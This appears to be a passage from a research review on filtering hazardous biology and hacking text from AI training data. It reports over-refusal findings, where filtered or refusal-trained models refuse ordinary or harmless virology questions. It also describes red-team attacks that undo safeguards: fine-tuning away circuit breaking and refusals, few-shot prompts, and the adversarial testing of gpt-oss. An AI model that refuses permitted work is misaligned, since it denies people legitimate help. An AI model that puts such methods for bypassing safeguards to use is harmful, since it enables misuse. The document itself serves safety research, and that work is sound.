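Fine-tuning on permitted data can also restore some of the ability that filtering removed. The researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model only on measurements of mutations in nonviral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins improved, closing 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33 percent on another. The unfiltered model also improved and stayed ahead. Training on the effects of mutations seems to carry over to viruses, whereas O'Brien's language models learned no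 virology from encyclopedia articles.

### The cost for a language model

The protein study also estimated the cost of the attack on the models of O'Brien and colleagues, who had reported about 17 hours on two H200 chips, a newer version of the H100. If that covers all four runs, the total is 34 chip-hours, and one run that adjusts every weight takes perhaps 10. At $5 per chip-hour, that run would cost $50.

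A separate calculation gives about the same answer. Fine-tuning takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so 6.86 billion weights and 305 million tokens require

$$6\times(6.86\times10^{9})\times(3.05\times10^{8})\approx 12.6\times10^{18}\ \text{operations}$$

At 34 percent of peak speed, this again takes about 10 hours on one chip. If the 17 hours is instead the time for each run, the cost rises to $170, which a serious attacker could still easily afford. Both amounts cover one run of the attack, whether or not the model fully recovers, and exclude failed attempts and the work of setting up the training.

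O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the skill and equipment to run several thousand. They didn't claim that 10,000 steps was a lot in absolute terms.

### A partial recovery in a genome model

The evidence for genome models is weaker. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tried to restore the missing viral knowledge in a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned the model on 110 publicly available genomes of harmful viruses that infect humans and kept another 12 for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on 181 genomes of viruses that infect bacteria.

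They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model's prediction is spread across. DNA has four letters, so guessing at random gives a perplexity of 4.

| Version of Evo 2 | Perplexity on the 110 training genomes | Perplexity on the 12 test genomes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on viruses of bacteria | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

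The model learned the training genomes well but improved only a little on genomes it hadn't seen, where the difference from the control wasn't statistically significant.

Black and colleagues also tested whether the models, none of which had trained on the virus that causes Covid-19, could identify mutations that help it evade antibodies. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the version trained on human viruses scored 0.59. The original and the control did no better than chance, and a specialized tool scored 0.8. So fine-tuning restored some of this ability, but much less than an attacker could get from existing software.

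Black and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can circumvent the filter. Their results show at most a partial recovery, and nobody can say what share of the lost ability came back, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. They may also have underestimated how much fine-tuning can recover, because they used few genomes and, to save computing, shortened the stretch of DNA the model could read at once from a million letters to about 4,000. They didn't test whether the model could write viral genomes.

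Restoring some of the missing ability may not require new data. The AI data company Scale AI and several research groups reported that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of models such as Evo 2 despite filtering, and that common techniques can recover it.

### Training against the removed text

A developer could try to make the missing subject harder to learn by adding false information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having Claude rewrite the biology papers with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and mixing the results into the last stage of pretraining. On the multiple-choice test, this seemed to slow fine-tuning attacks slightly. On other tests it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology exposed them to more of the vocabulary.

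Glarou and Jaggi had more success with DETER, which uses the removed text as a negative example. The filter removed the most medical web documents, which held 20 percent of all tokens, and the material for the suppression steps came from the most medical quarter of that text. Each suppression step, one for every 50 ordinary steps, increases the loss on this material:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_F(\theta)$$

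Here $\eta$ is the current step size of ordinary training and $c$ is the strength of suppression, usually 5. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient to make text more predictable. Gradient ascent adds the gradient instead, making the text less predictable. This tends to damage a finished model's general abilities, but during pretraining the 50 ordinary steps between ascent steps can repair much of the damage.

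Like Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi counted a filtered model as recovered when it reached the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed papers. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens that took. RMU was used in addition to document filtering.

| Weights | Document filtering | Filtering and RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
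| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

The 20-fold increase at the largest size came with little decline in general ability. The DETER model's loss on biology exam answers was only slightly higher than with filtering alone.

Training algorithms keep running averages of past gradients to smooth their steps, and suppression needs its own averages, separate from those used in ordinary training. When Glarou and Jaggi let suppression and ordinary training share these averages in their smallest model, the loss on medical papers rose by 11 instead of 0.5, and the loss on biology papers rose by 26 instead of 0.6. The model still recovered its medical performance as quickly as it did with separate averages, so sharing them had damaged the model without making medicine any harder to learn.

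The 20-fold figure applies only to predicting PubMed text. On medical exam questions, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering throughout the longest attack, but by the end it was no better than token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi suggest combining DETER with token filtering but haven't tried it. They pretrained each model only once and used a weaker suppression setting at the largest model size, so it is also uncertain whether the advantage grows with size.

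In absolute terms, all of this training takes very little time and money. At the prices the protein researchers assumed, training on 2.09 million tokens would take about 40 seconds on one chip and cost 4 cents. Filtering alone would delay an attacker by about 2 seconds.

### Why the token counts differ so much

The 0.10 million tokens needed for recovery may not contradict O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million, because the two figures count different things and come from models of different sizes.

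| Experiment | What the tokens measure | Tokens (millions) | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filtering, 1 billion weights | Reaching the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed | 0.10 | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER, 1 billion weights | Same | 2.09 | 0.01% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion weights | Length of the attack | 305 | 0.06% |
| Protein study, 3 billion weights | Reaching the unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins | 790–1,310 | 0.25–0.42% |

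Average loss on medical papers is an easy target for the attacked model to match. It is fine-tuned on PubMed, while the unfiltered model it is compared with was trained on web pages and gets no such fine-tuning. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from learning how medical papers are written, including their section headings, stock phrases and citation style. A model can learn these from a few papers and match the unfiltered model's average loss while still knowing less medicine.

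O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of particular facts. Imitating the style of a virology paper doesn't help a model choose between four statements about a viral vector, and a model may have to read about a fact several times to learn it. Their result is closer to what an attacker would care about. But they didn't report how many tokens their models needed to recover, so dividing 305 million by 0.10 million doesn't measure how much stronger their filter was.

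The protein figures are harder to compare with the others. An amino acid carries much less information than a word. The unfiltered protein model also trained on viral sequences of the same kind as those in the test, so the attacked model couldn't catch up just by learning a new format. That may be one reason it needed so many tokens.

None of these measures shows when a model becomes dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only 43 percent on the stricter biology test, so a filtered model retrained to match it would still give an attacker poor advice.

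### Do larger models cost more to restore?

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining compute. The protein study found the opposite for its own models. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers chose the amount of pretraining. With $N$ weights, $n$ fine-tuning tokens and $D$ pretraining tokens, the share is

$$\frac{6Nn}{6ND}=\frac{n}{D}$$

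Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more pretraining data. If every model needed the same number of fine-tuning tokens, those tokens would be a smaller share of the pretraining data for larger models. The protein models all trained on 315 billion tokens, so their share would stay constant.

Glarou and Jaggi's results show that document filtering can seem to get weaker or stronger as models grow, depending on how the effort to undo it is measured. As their models grew ninefold, the number of tokens needed to recover what was filtered out fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10 million. As a share of pretraining tokens, it fell twelvefold. The compute needed for the attack rose sevenfold, because each token takes more compute to process in a larger model.

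Some of the disagreement is real. The protein models needed about three times as many tokens at 650 million weights as at 150 million. Larger models learned faster from each token, but filtering had also put them further behind. Between 650 million and 3 billion weights, the ranges for tokens needed overlap, so the further rise in compute may come entirely from the greater compute used per token. With DETER, the number of tokens needed rose fivefold over Glarou and Jaggi's range of model sizes.

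The protein researchers think recovery could become expensive for much larger models. A model with a trillion weights is about 146 times as large as the one O'Brien and colleagues attacked. By rough extrapolation, the computing for the same attack would cost about $7,000 if 305 million tokens were still enough, or about $1 million if the number of tokens also had to grow 146-fold. Nobody has tested filtering near this size, and many of the largest models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which would make the attack cheaper.

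### Is data the real obstacle?

O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker may run short of good data before compute. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and the researchers infer that a suitable collection of text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Text on real weapons might be even harder to assemble than a harmless proxy.

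The $200,000 is a poor guide to this cost, because it also paid for specialists to write and check thousands of exam questions. An attacker needs only text, which in this experiment consisted of published papers. An attacker could find hazardous documents with the same kind of filter a developer uses to remove them. O'Brien and colleagues' full filtering run took about 2,900 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $12,000 at $4 an hour. That is consistent with their guess of tens of thousands of dollars, and more than a hundred times the cost of the fine-tuning. They evidently saw some risk in releasing the documents they had filtered out, since they withheld them but published their models.

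The amount of text needed is also uncertain. The papers in their attack averaged about 6,200 tokens. At that length, Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model recovered its PubMed loss after the equivalent of 16 papers, and the DETER model after about 335. One person could quickly collect either number. If an attacker instead needs all 24,453 papers to restore particular facts, choosing them takes expertise or a good classifier. O'Brien and colleagues say it is not well understood how the effort put into a dataset affects the success of the attack.

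The argument mostly fails for biological models, because public databases hold most of the relevant sequences, already labeled by species. The protein researchers used public data, as did Black and colleagues. The protein study therefore leaves out the cost of finding data, but notes that this cost may matter for other kinds of model.

An attacker would struggle to find dangerous knowledge that has never been published, but a web corpus wouldn't contain it either, so filtering isn't what keeps it out of the model. The documents a filter removes were available to the developer and are often still available to others. An attacker has to find them again among hundreds of millions of documents, but only one attacker has to do so, because that person can upload the restored model for everyone else to download, as with models stripped of their refusals.

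Controlling the data at its source would make recovery harder. The protein researchers found that removing some families of viruses had little effect on predictions for the remaining families, so their models evidently depended on data from each family and couldn't infer much about it from the others. If laboratories restricted access to new data on a dangerous family, an attacker might have nothing to fine-tune on. This can't work for sequences and papers that are already public.

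## What can a filtered model still do?

Fine-tuning puts missing knowledge back into a model's weights. A user without access to the weights can instead paste the knowledge into the prompt or let the model look it up. A filtered model can also read, reason and write programs, which may be enough for it to work out some of what the filter removed.

### Reading what it never learned

O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers they had used in their fine-tuning attacks and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory but a nonexpert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. They tested the models both without the abstract in the prompt ("closed-book") and with it ("open-book").

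The filtered models did well on the open-book version of the test, which mostly measures reading comprehension, a skill a model can learn from text on any subject. Models with circuit breaking, whether or not they were also filtered, tended to get the questions wrong even when the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, so it works on a pasted passage as well as on what the model learned in training.

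Filtering and circuit breaking complement each other in other ways. One few-shot attack put 16 solved examples before the real question. Filtered models resisted this attack less well than models with circuit breaking, and models with both safeguards resisted it well. Filtering did better on average than circuit breaking against strings of characters that an algorithm had optimized to bring out the dangerous knowledge.

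But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book test. Fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking, leaving a filtered model that can still use information in a document it is given. The filter therefore adds little protection against an attacker who already has the right document. Such an attacker may not need any hazardous text for the fine-tuning, since ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking in the earlier experiments.

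Circuit breaking also conflicts with O'Brien and colleagues' idea of giving trusted users a filtered model and a restricted library. A model that can't interpret hazardous passages can't use the library, so the developer would have to leave circuit breaking out of the version for trusted users.

A filtered model can still read search results. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could read them without the model, so the model probably adds little. That is right for their own test, because they designed the questions so that a nonexpert could answer them from the abstract. The argument is less convincing for a project that no single document describes. A capable model could explain a method to someone without the training to follow it, or compare dozens of papers that disagree, and filtering is meant to preserve these general skills.

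Still, missing knowledge probably makes a model a worse researcher. A model that can take in 500,000 tokens at once has room for only about 80 of the 24,453 papers in the fine-tuning collection, so someone has to choose which ones. Choosing good search terms and noticing that a source is wrong take some knowledge of the field, which the filtered model lacks. The open-book test doesn't measure this handicap, because it supplied the right abstract every time.

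Rathi and Radford accept that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few search results. They think this risk is partly offset because the model would have to reason about the subject at length in writing, which gives a classifier much more text in which to detect the danger. This helps only while a company runs the model and can read its reasoning.

### Working out the missing facts

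A filter might remove every document on how to build a bomb but leave physics and chemistry textbooks, news reports, and novels that describe bombings. A capable enough model might work out the missing instructions from these, perhaps for a user who describes the effect they want and never names the weapon. The developer can't filter out this ability because it is the same reasoning that makes the model useful.

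Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, explain the problem by distinguishing knowledge from capabilities. A particular fact may come from a few documents that a developer can find and remove, but a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, each of which may be harmless. Their example is a model that rebuilds a security exploit from basic programming concepts.

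*Connecting the Dots* (2024) provides the most direct evidence for the objection. It tested whether models can infer a fact from hints scattered across their training data. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. Without examples in the prompt or written reasoning, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it.

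This was an easier task than reconstructing filtered knowledge. The model already knew about Paris and only had to recognize it. The hints also made up the entire fine-tuning set, and they determined the answer, since a few distances are enough to fix a point on a map. In much of biology, general principles rarely determine the answer. A model may make a good guess about what a particular mutation does to a particular virus, but it can't deduce the effect from textbooks, so somebody has to run the experiment.

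Good guesses may not be enough if a project depends on many of them. Suppose it needs $n$ missing facts, and the model infers each one correctly with probability $r$, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is

$$r^n$$

With $r=0.8$ and $n=10$, this is about 11 percent. A user without expertise also won't know which of the ten answers is wrong. If the user can check each answer and ask again, up to $k$ times, the chance rises to

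$$\bigl(1-(1-r)^k\bigr)^n$$

With three tries per fact, the figure is about 92 percent. Reconstruction is therefore a much greater danger in fields where answers are easy to check.

Experiments on filtered models give mixed evidence. O'Brien and colleagues' models scored close to chance on the cloze test, and in Rathi and Radford's experiments filtering became more effective as models grew, so neither set of experiments shows any sign that models reconstruct what was filtered out. But these models are too weak to deduce much. The protein models look somewhat more worrying. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered models still improved at predicting viral mutations as they grew, a little over a third as much as unfiltered ones did, so some knowledge about viruses evidently follows from general knowledge about proteins.

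Today's leading models reason far better than any model in these experiments. To find out whether they could reconstruct what a filter removed, a developer would have to pretrain a strong reasoning model with and without the filter, then test both versions with direct and indirect questions about the removed material.

### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering seems to work for scientific facts, but it has worked less well against bad behavior. Two 2025 papers, *Safety Pretraining* by Maini, Goyal and colleagues and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by Kenneth Li and colleagues, describe models trained on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text. After the same safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack through the prompt than unfiltered ones. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behavior to avoid it.

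O'Brien and colleagues propose that this is true of propensities but not of knowledge. A propensity is a tendency to behave in some way, such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests, and it requires no rare information. Knowledge of a virus, however, is precise and comes from a small number of documents. If those documents are missing from the training data, changing the model's propensities will not supply that knowledge.

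They tested part of this on the same two small models from Maini and colleagues that they had attacked by fine-tuning. GPT-4o graded the answers to 250 harmful requests. The filtered model, which had resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, was much more vulnerable on average to few-shot prompts. Circuit breaking protected both models fairly well, while training them on compliant but incompetent answers did not.

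The results fit the explanation, but they are only a weak test of it. O'Brien and colleagues warn against generalizing from such small models to leading ones. The evidence on knowledge also comes from different models, with a different filter and a different kind of test. A better experiment would be to train otherwise identical models, with toxic text filtered from one's training data and virology from the other's, then attack both and measure their compliance and knowledge.

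A developer shouldn't expect a biology filter to make a model less willing to help an attacker. The model would still write a threatening letter if asked, unless another safeguard prevented it.

### Can an ignorant model learn to refuse?

Filtering doesn't teach a model how to respond to questions about the removed subject. Glarou and Jaggi point out that its behavior there emerges from the rest of its training. It may give a made-up answer, as Rathi and Radford's model did when it attributed botulism to peer pressure. A developer would usually prefer a refusal, but filtering could make refusal training harder if a model must learn what is dangerous in order to refuse it.

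Rathi and Radford tested this with their largest models, which already had chat training. They fine-tuned each one to refuse consumer health questions with a single sentence and to answer ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the resulting models on new questions of both kinds.

- The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests.
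- The model trained with loss masking, which reads medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them, refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model. It didn't refuse ordinary requests either.
- The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford think that a model trained with token filtering learns to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This is easier than recognizing toxic text, which consists of ordinary words the model has seen many times in other contexts. Their probes support this explanation, since a simple classifier using the filtered models' activity could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as one using the unfiltered model's, and the difference shrank as the models grew. The over-refusal after document filtering might have a related cause, though they didn't test this.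 Document filtering leaves stray medical passages in the training data and removes a good deal of nonmedical text, so the line between familiar and unfamiliar is less clear.

A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar can't make fine distinctions within the subject filtered out of its training data. When Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one. A developer would have trouble getting such a model to discuss one field and refuse the other.

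In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue for the opposite of filtering, which is to teach the model the dangerous answers so that it can refuse more precisely. They train a finished model further on biology papers, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune it to answer dangerous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The company serving the model to the public never inserts the marker.

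The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to answer in its own words. An answer counted as actionable if at least one of three AI judges found specific detail in it, such as procedures or quantities. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Dangerous questions refused | Dangerous questions with actionable answers | Harmless virology questions refused | Harmless virology questions answered correctly |
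|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 45.0 | 0.0 | 34.3 |
| Refusals only | 94.7 | 3.5 | 48.2 | 21.7 |
| Marker method | 87.9 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| RMU | 0.4 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 24.7 |

The marker method wrongly refused 30 percent of virology questions, which is still a lot, but fewer than ordinary refusal training did. The RMU model got 91 percent of the dangerous questions wrong and refused almost none, yet about one in seven of its answers still contained actionable detail. On the 142 questions whose correct answers were actionable, the share was 39 percent. A filtered model might do better, because RMU leaves knowledge in the weights, but a wrong answer isn't necessarily harmless. This is a reason to train a filtered model to refuse as well.

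Lee and colleagues also ran a randomized test of whether knowledge helps a model limit its refusals to dangerous questions. They varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data from 30 to 100 percent and kept everything else the same. Models that could answer more of the dangerous questions with the marker present tended to limit their refusals better, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 training runs.

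All of these models had learned biology in pretraining. The least knowledgeable ones were then given mostly wrong answers, which may confuse a model in ways that filtering wouldn't. The two papers also set different tasks. Rathi and Radford's models had to separate medicine from everyday requests, while Lee and colleagues' had to separate dangerous biology from ordinary virology. Both results could be right, because a filtered model may refuse questions about a whole missing subject quite well and still lack the knowledge to tell which questions within that subject are dangerous. The marker method doesn't protect open-weight models, because the dangerous answers are still in the model and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away.

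### Why hacking is harder to filter than virology

A model can be an excellent programmer without knowing how to grow a virus, but it's much harder to make one that programs well and can't find security flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) observes that leading developers have invested heavily, for ordinary commercial reasons, in models that understand and write code, and that these skills carry over directly to finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes models' skill at finding flaws in public code to the large amount of training data. A filter that removed that data would also remove the coding ability that makes the model worth selling to programmers.

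Even text explicitly about security is hard to divide into safe and dangerous material. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test built from 430 tasks in vulnerable software, separates three levels of help. An analysis explains what a flaw is and where it is. A proof of concept triggers the flaw, for instance by making the program crash, and an exploit uses it to run the attacker's code or get unauthorized access. Someone repairing the software needs the analysis and often the proof of concept, but an attacker can start from both. Public code collections also use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, so a filter can't rely on these labels.

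Researchers who build small datasets can leave out documents that are hard to classify. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025), a study of unlearning, used a language model to score reports on cyber threats from 0 to 5 for their relevance to attacks. Reports that scored 5 became the forget set, those below 2 became the retain set, and the researchers discarded the rest because they mixed both kinds of content. A developer filtering a pretraining corpus has to either keep the mixed documents, including the content relevant to attacks, or remove them and lose the other content too.

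The standard test has the same problem. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people checked 128 of the WMDP cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 tested ordinary computing, such as which command changes a file's permissions. The model in that study started at 58 percent. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 ordinary questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score

$$\frac{0.25\times108+0.58\times20}{128}\approx 30\%$$

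so a score of 25 percent would mean that it had lost harmless knowledge as well. The same calculation gives about 28 percent for Zephyr-7B, the model that *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* brought down to 26.5. The difference is small enough to be chance. In any case, choosing the right option on an exam is a long way from breaking into a computer.

A model can also learn hacking without reading about it, through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This works well for hacking because a program can check whether an attack succeeded. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* gives this ease of checking as a reason to expect AI to affect cybersecurity early. Being able to check guesses also makes it easier to reconstruct missing facts, as in the calculation with three tries per fact. A model that guesses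 wrong about a piece of software can run its attempt, read the error message and try again in seconds, whereas checking a guess about a virus may take weeks in a laboratory.

Beam, a language model from 2026, acquired some hacking skill even though its developer filtered its training data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer excluded collections of exploits, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' methods. It trained Beam on real code changes from GitHub and on tasks in shell scripting, systems programming and networking, followed by about four weeks of reinforcement learning on software and other tasks. The developer rated the model "competent but clearly bounded" on 50 hacking challenges. Measuring how much the exclusions lowered that result would require a version of Beam trained without them.

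Filtering more strictly would hurt defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of automated penetration testing, in which a system attacks a network to find weaknesses that the network's owner could repair or an intruder could exploit. Barez and colleagues add that a model without detailed knowledge of vulnerabilities may fail to notice and avoid them in new situations. A coding assistant with this limitation could write insecure software for people who have no interest in hacking, and give attackers more opportunities than the filter removed.

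A filtered model can probably still do more in chemistry than in virology, and less than in hacking. It can infer more from general chemistry than from general biology, but checking a guess in chemistry still takes a laboratory. The evidence is thin because Anthropic's filtering experiment pooled chemistry with other hazards, and Li and colleagues didn't try to make a model unlearn it.

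## What do developers use, and on what evidence do they release models?

Companies that host their own models mostly rely on trained refusals and classifiers. Some also filter their training data, but they rarely disclose which hazardous subjects they filter out, how much data they remove or how they checked the filter. The most thorough published test of an open-weight model is probably still OpenAI's from August 2025, when it attacked gpt-oss before releasing the weights.

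### What companies disclose about filtering

OpenAI has been more specific about filtering for that open model, gpt-oss, than for its hosted ones. It disclosed that it had filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards from gpt-oss's training data. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions filtering in one sentence and gives only personal information as an example. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, adds that the company filtered text for "quality and safety" and screened out illegal content, but doesn't mention filtering for weapons or cyberattacks.

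Astra still knows a great deal, despite whatever OpenAI removed. It answered 84.8 percent of 400 WMDP questions correctly. Exam shortcuts may explain some of that score, but Astra also did far better than human experts on a test of virology laboratory problems. Its safety therefore depends mostly on other measures. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, and to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as a possible risk. It also added classifiers and monitors the model's tool use.

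Anthropic relies on similar layers for Claude Fable, its most capable generally available model. The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes safeguards that detect risky biology and cybersecurity questions, but doesn't mention filtering hazardous text from the training data, although Anthropic's researchers had tested such filters in 2025. xAI has relied more on instructions in the system prompt.

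Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists safety filtering as a step in preparing the training data but doesn't name the subjects filtered. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes filters for adult content, personal information and websites that Meta ranked as harmful. These filters can't have removed much of the biology that WMDP covers, because the largest Llama 3 model scored about 85 percent on WMDP's biology questions.

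Outsiders could best judge a filter by comparing two models that differ only in whether the developer filtered their training data. Of these companies, only Moonshot has published such a comparison for a model it offers to the public, and that comparison covers hacking rather than biology.

### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

A developer can't recall an open-weight model or add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives this as a reason to test what an attacker could turn the model into. The company asked whether fine-tuning could bring the model up to OpenAI's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

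OpenAI started with the training data, reusing the hazard filter it had built for GPT-4o and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. The model card's description of pretraining doesn't give the filter's error rate or the share of text it removed.

Wallace and colleagues then took the role of an attacker who had expert knowledge and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not pretrain a comparable model. Pretraining gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of H100 chip time, which would cost about $8 million at $4 an hour.

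For biology, OpenAI removed the model's refusals and used reinforcement learning to make it better at answering questions while searching the web. The training tasks included answering public and in-house biology questions and finding mistakes that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. The resulting model scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how, but lower than o3 on the other in-house tests. It still did worse than human experts at debugging protocols. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High capability threshold.

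The comparison with other open models was closer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that the modified gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. OpenAI also added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which other Chinese developers released during the testing. With these included, at least one open model came close to the modified gpt-oss on most of the tests, so OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss wouldn't significantly advance what open models could do.

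For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges, giving it access to a terminal and the web. Its score on professional-level challenges rose so little that the change could be due to chance. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Web searches helped in only 4 percent of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

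Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts in private, for instance while searching public code for flaws, but would risk discovery when attacking a live system.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field, and the company released the weights.

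### What the test could not show

A test like this can show that a model is dangerous, but it can't prove that it is safe. If $A$ is the set of attacks that the imagined attacker could afford, $T$ the smaller set that the researchers tried, and $c(a)$ the model's dangerous capability after attack $a$, then

$$\max_{a\in T}c(a)\ \le\ \max_{a\in A}c(a)$$

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data were small and their software for running the model was simple. They also didn't retrain the model on the documents the filter had removed, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence about filtering. Reinforcement learning is good at strengthening what a model can already do, but an attacker trying to restore missing facts would train on text that contains them, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their own filtered models. Web access may have supplied some of the missing facts.

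Wallace and colleagues looked for an effect of having less biology data by comparing gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had about twice as much. The two models performed about equally well on general tests, and o4-mini with its refusals removed also did about as well as gpt-oss on biology. The researchers concluded that halving the biology data had no substantial effect, and suggested that attackers might therefore gain little by adding it back.

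This is only weak evidence against filtering. Halving a dataset reduces the number of documents on a subject, while a filter tries to remove them all. If each document has a 50% chance of staying, a fact that appears in 20 documents disappears with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The two models also differed in other ways. Still, the comparison suggests that gpt-oss fell below OpenAI's threshold mainly because it was a weaker model, rather than because of what OpenAI had left out of its training data.

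Comparing a new model with existing ones can let risk build up over successive releases. If each release exceeds the best open model so far by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, every release looks acceptable, but after $n$ releases the best open model may have improved by $n\varepsilon$. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended judging absolute risk as well.

Outside reviewers, including SecureBio and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI 22 recommendations on its method. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. It declined an urgent request to run every test with stronger software that makes several attempts and picks the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain.

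### What later open releases tested

Later open releases have come with less evidence. OpenAI's follow-up, gpt-oss-safeguard, checks whether text complies with a policy the user writes. According to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*, OpenAI made it by fine-tuning gpt-oss. Attackers already had the gpt-oss weights, so this release probably added little risk.

In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai warned that its GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Two weeks is enough time to remove a model's refusals and measure what it can do, but not to pretrain a leading model again, so it was too late to filter the training data better.

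Moonshot went further in October, when it removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81 |
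| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) accurately led with the reduction, but the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. The cuts met that aim, since they moved the model from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. OpenAI used the same reasoning for gpt-oss, and the reasoning has the same weakness here.

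Moonshot AI probably left the material out of post-training rather than filtering it from the pretraining data, since its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training. Anyone with the weights could continue the post-training with hacking tasks, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much that would cost. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praised the company's frankness but noted that nobody outside it could check the figures until it published the weights, which it had promised to do by November 4.

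Kimi K3 had looked much less dangerous in independent tests. NIST reported that in 41 attempts it never developed an exploit that let it run its own code on the target, while the most capable models succeeded in an average of 20. If Moonshot's figures are right, three months of further development made that result out of date. A safety test on one version is weak evidence of what more post-training could produce from the same weights.

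### Biological models without viral data

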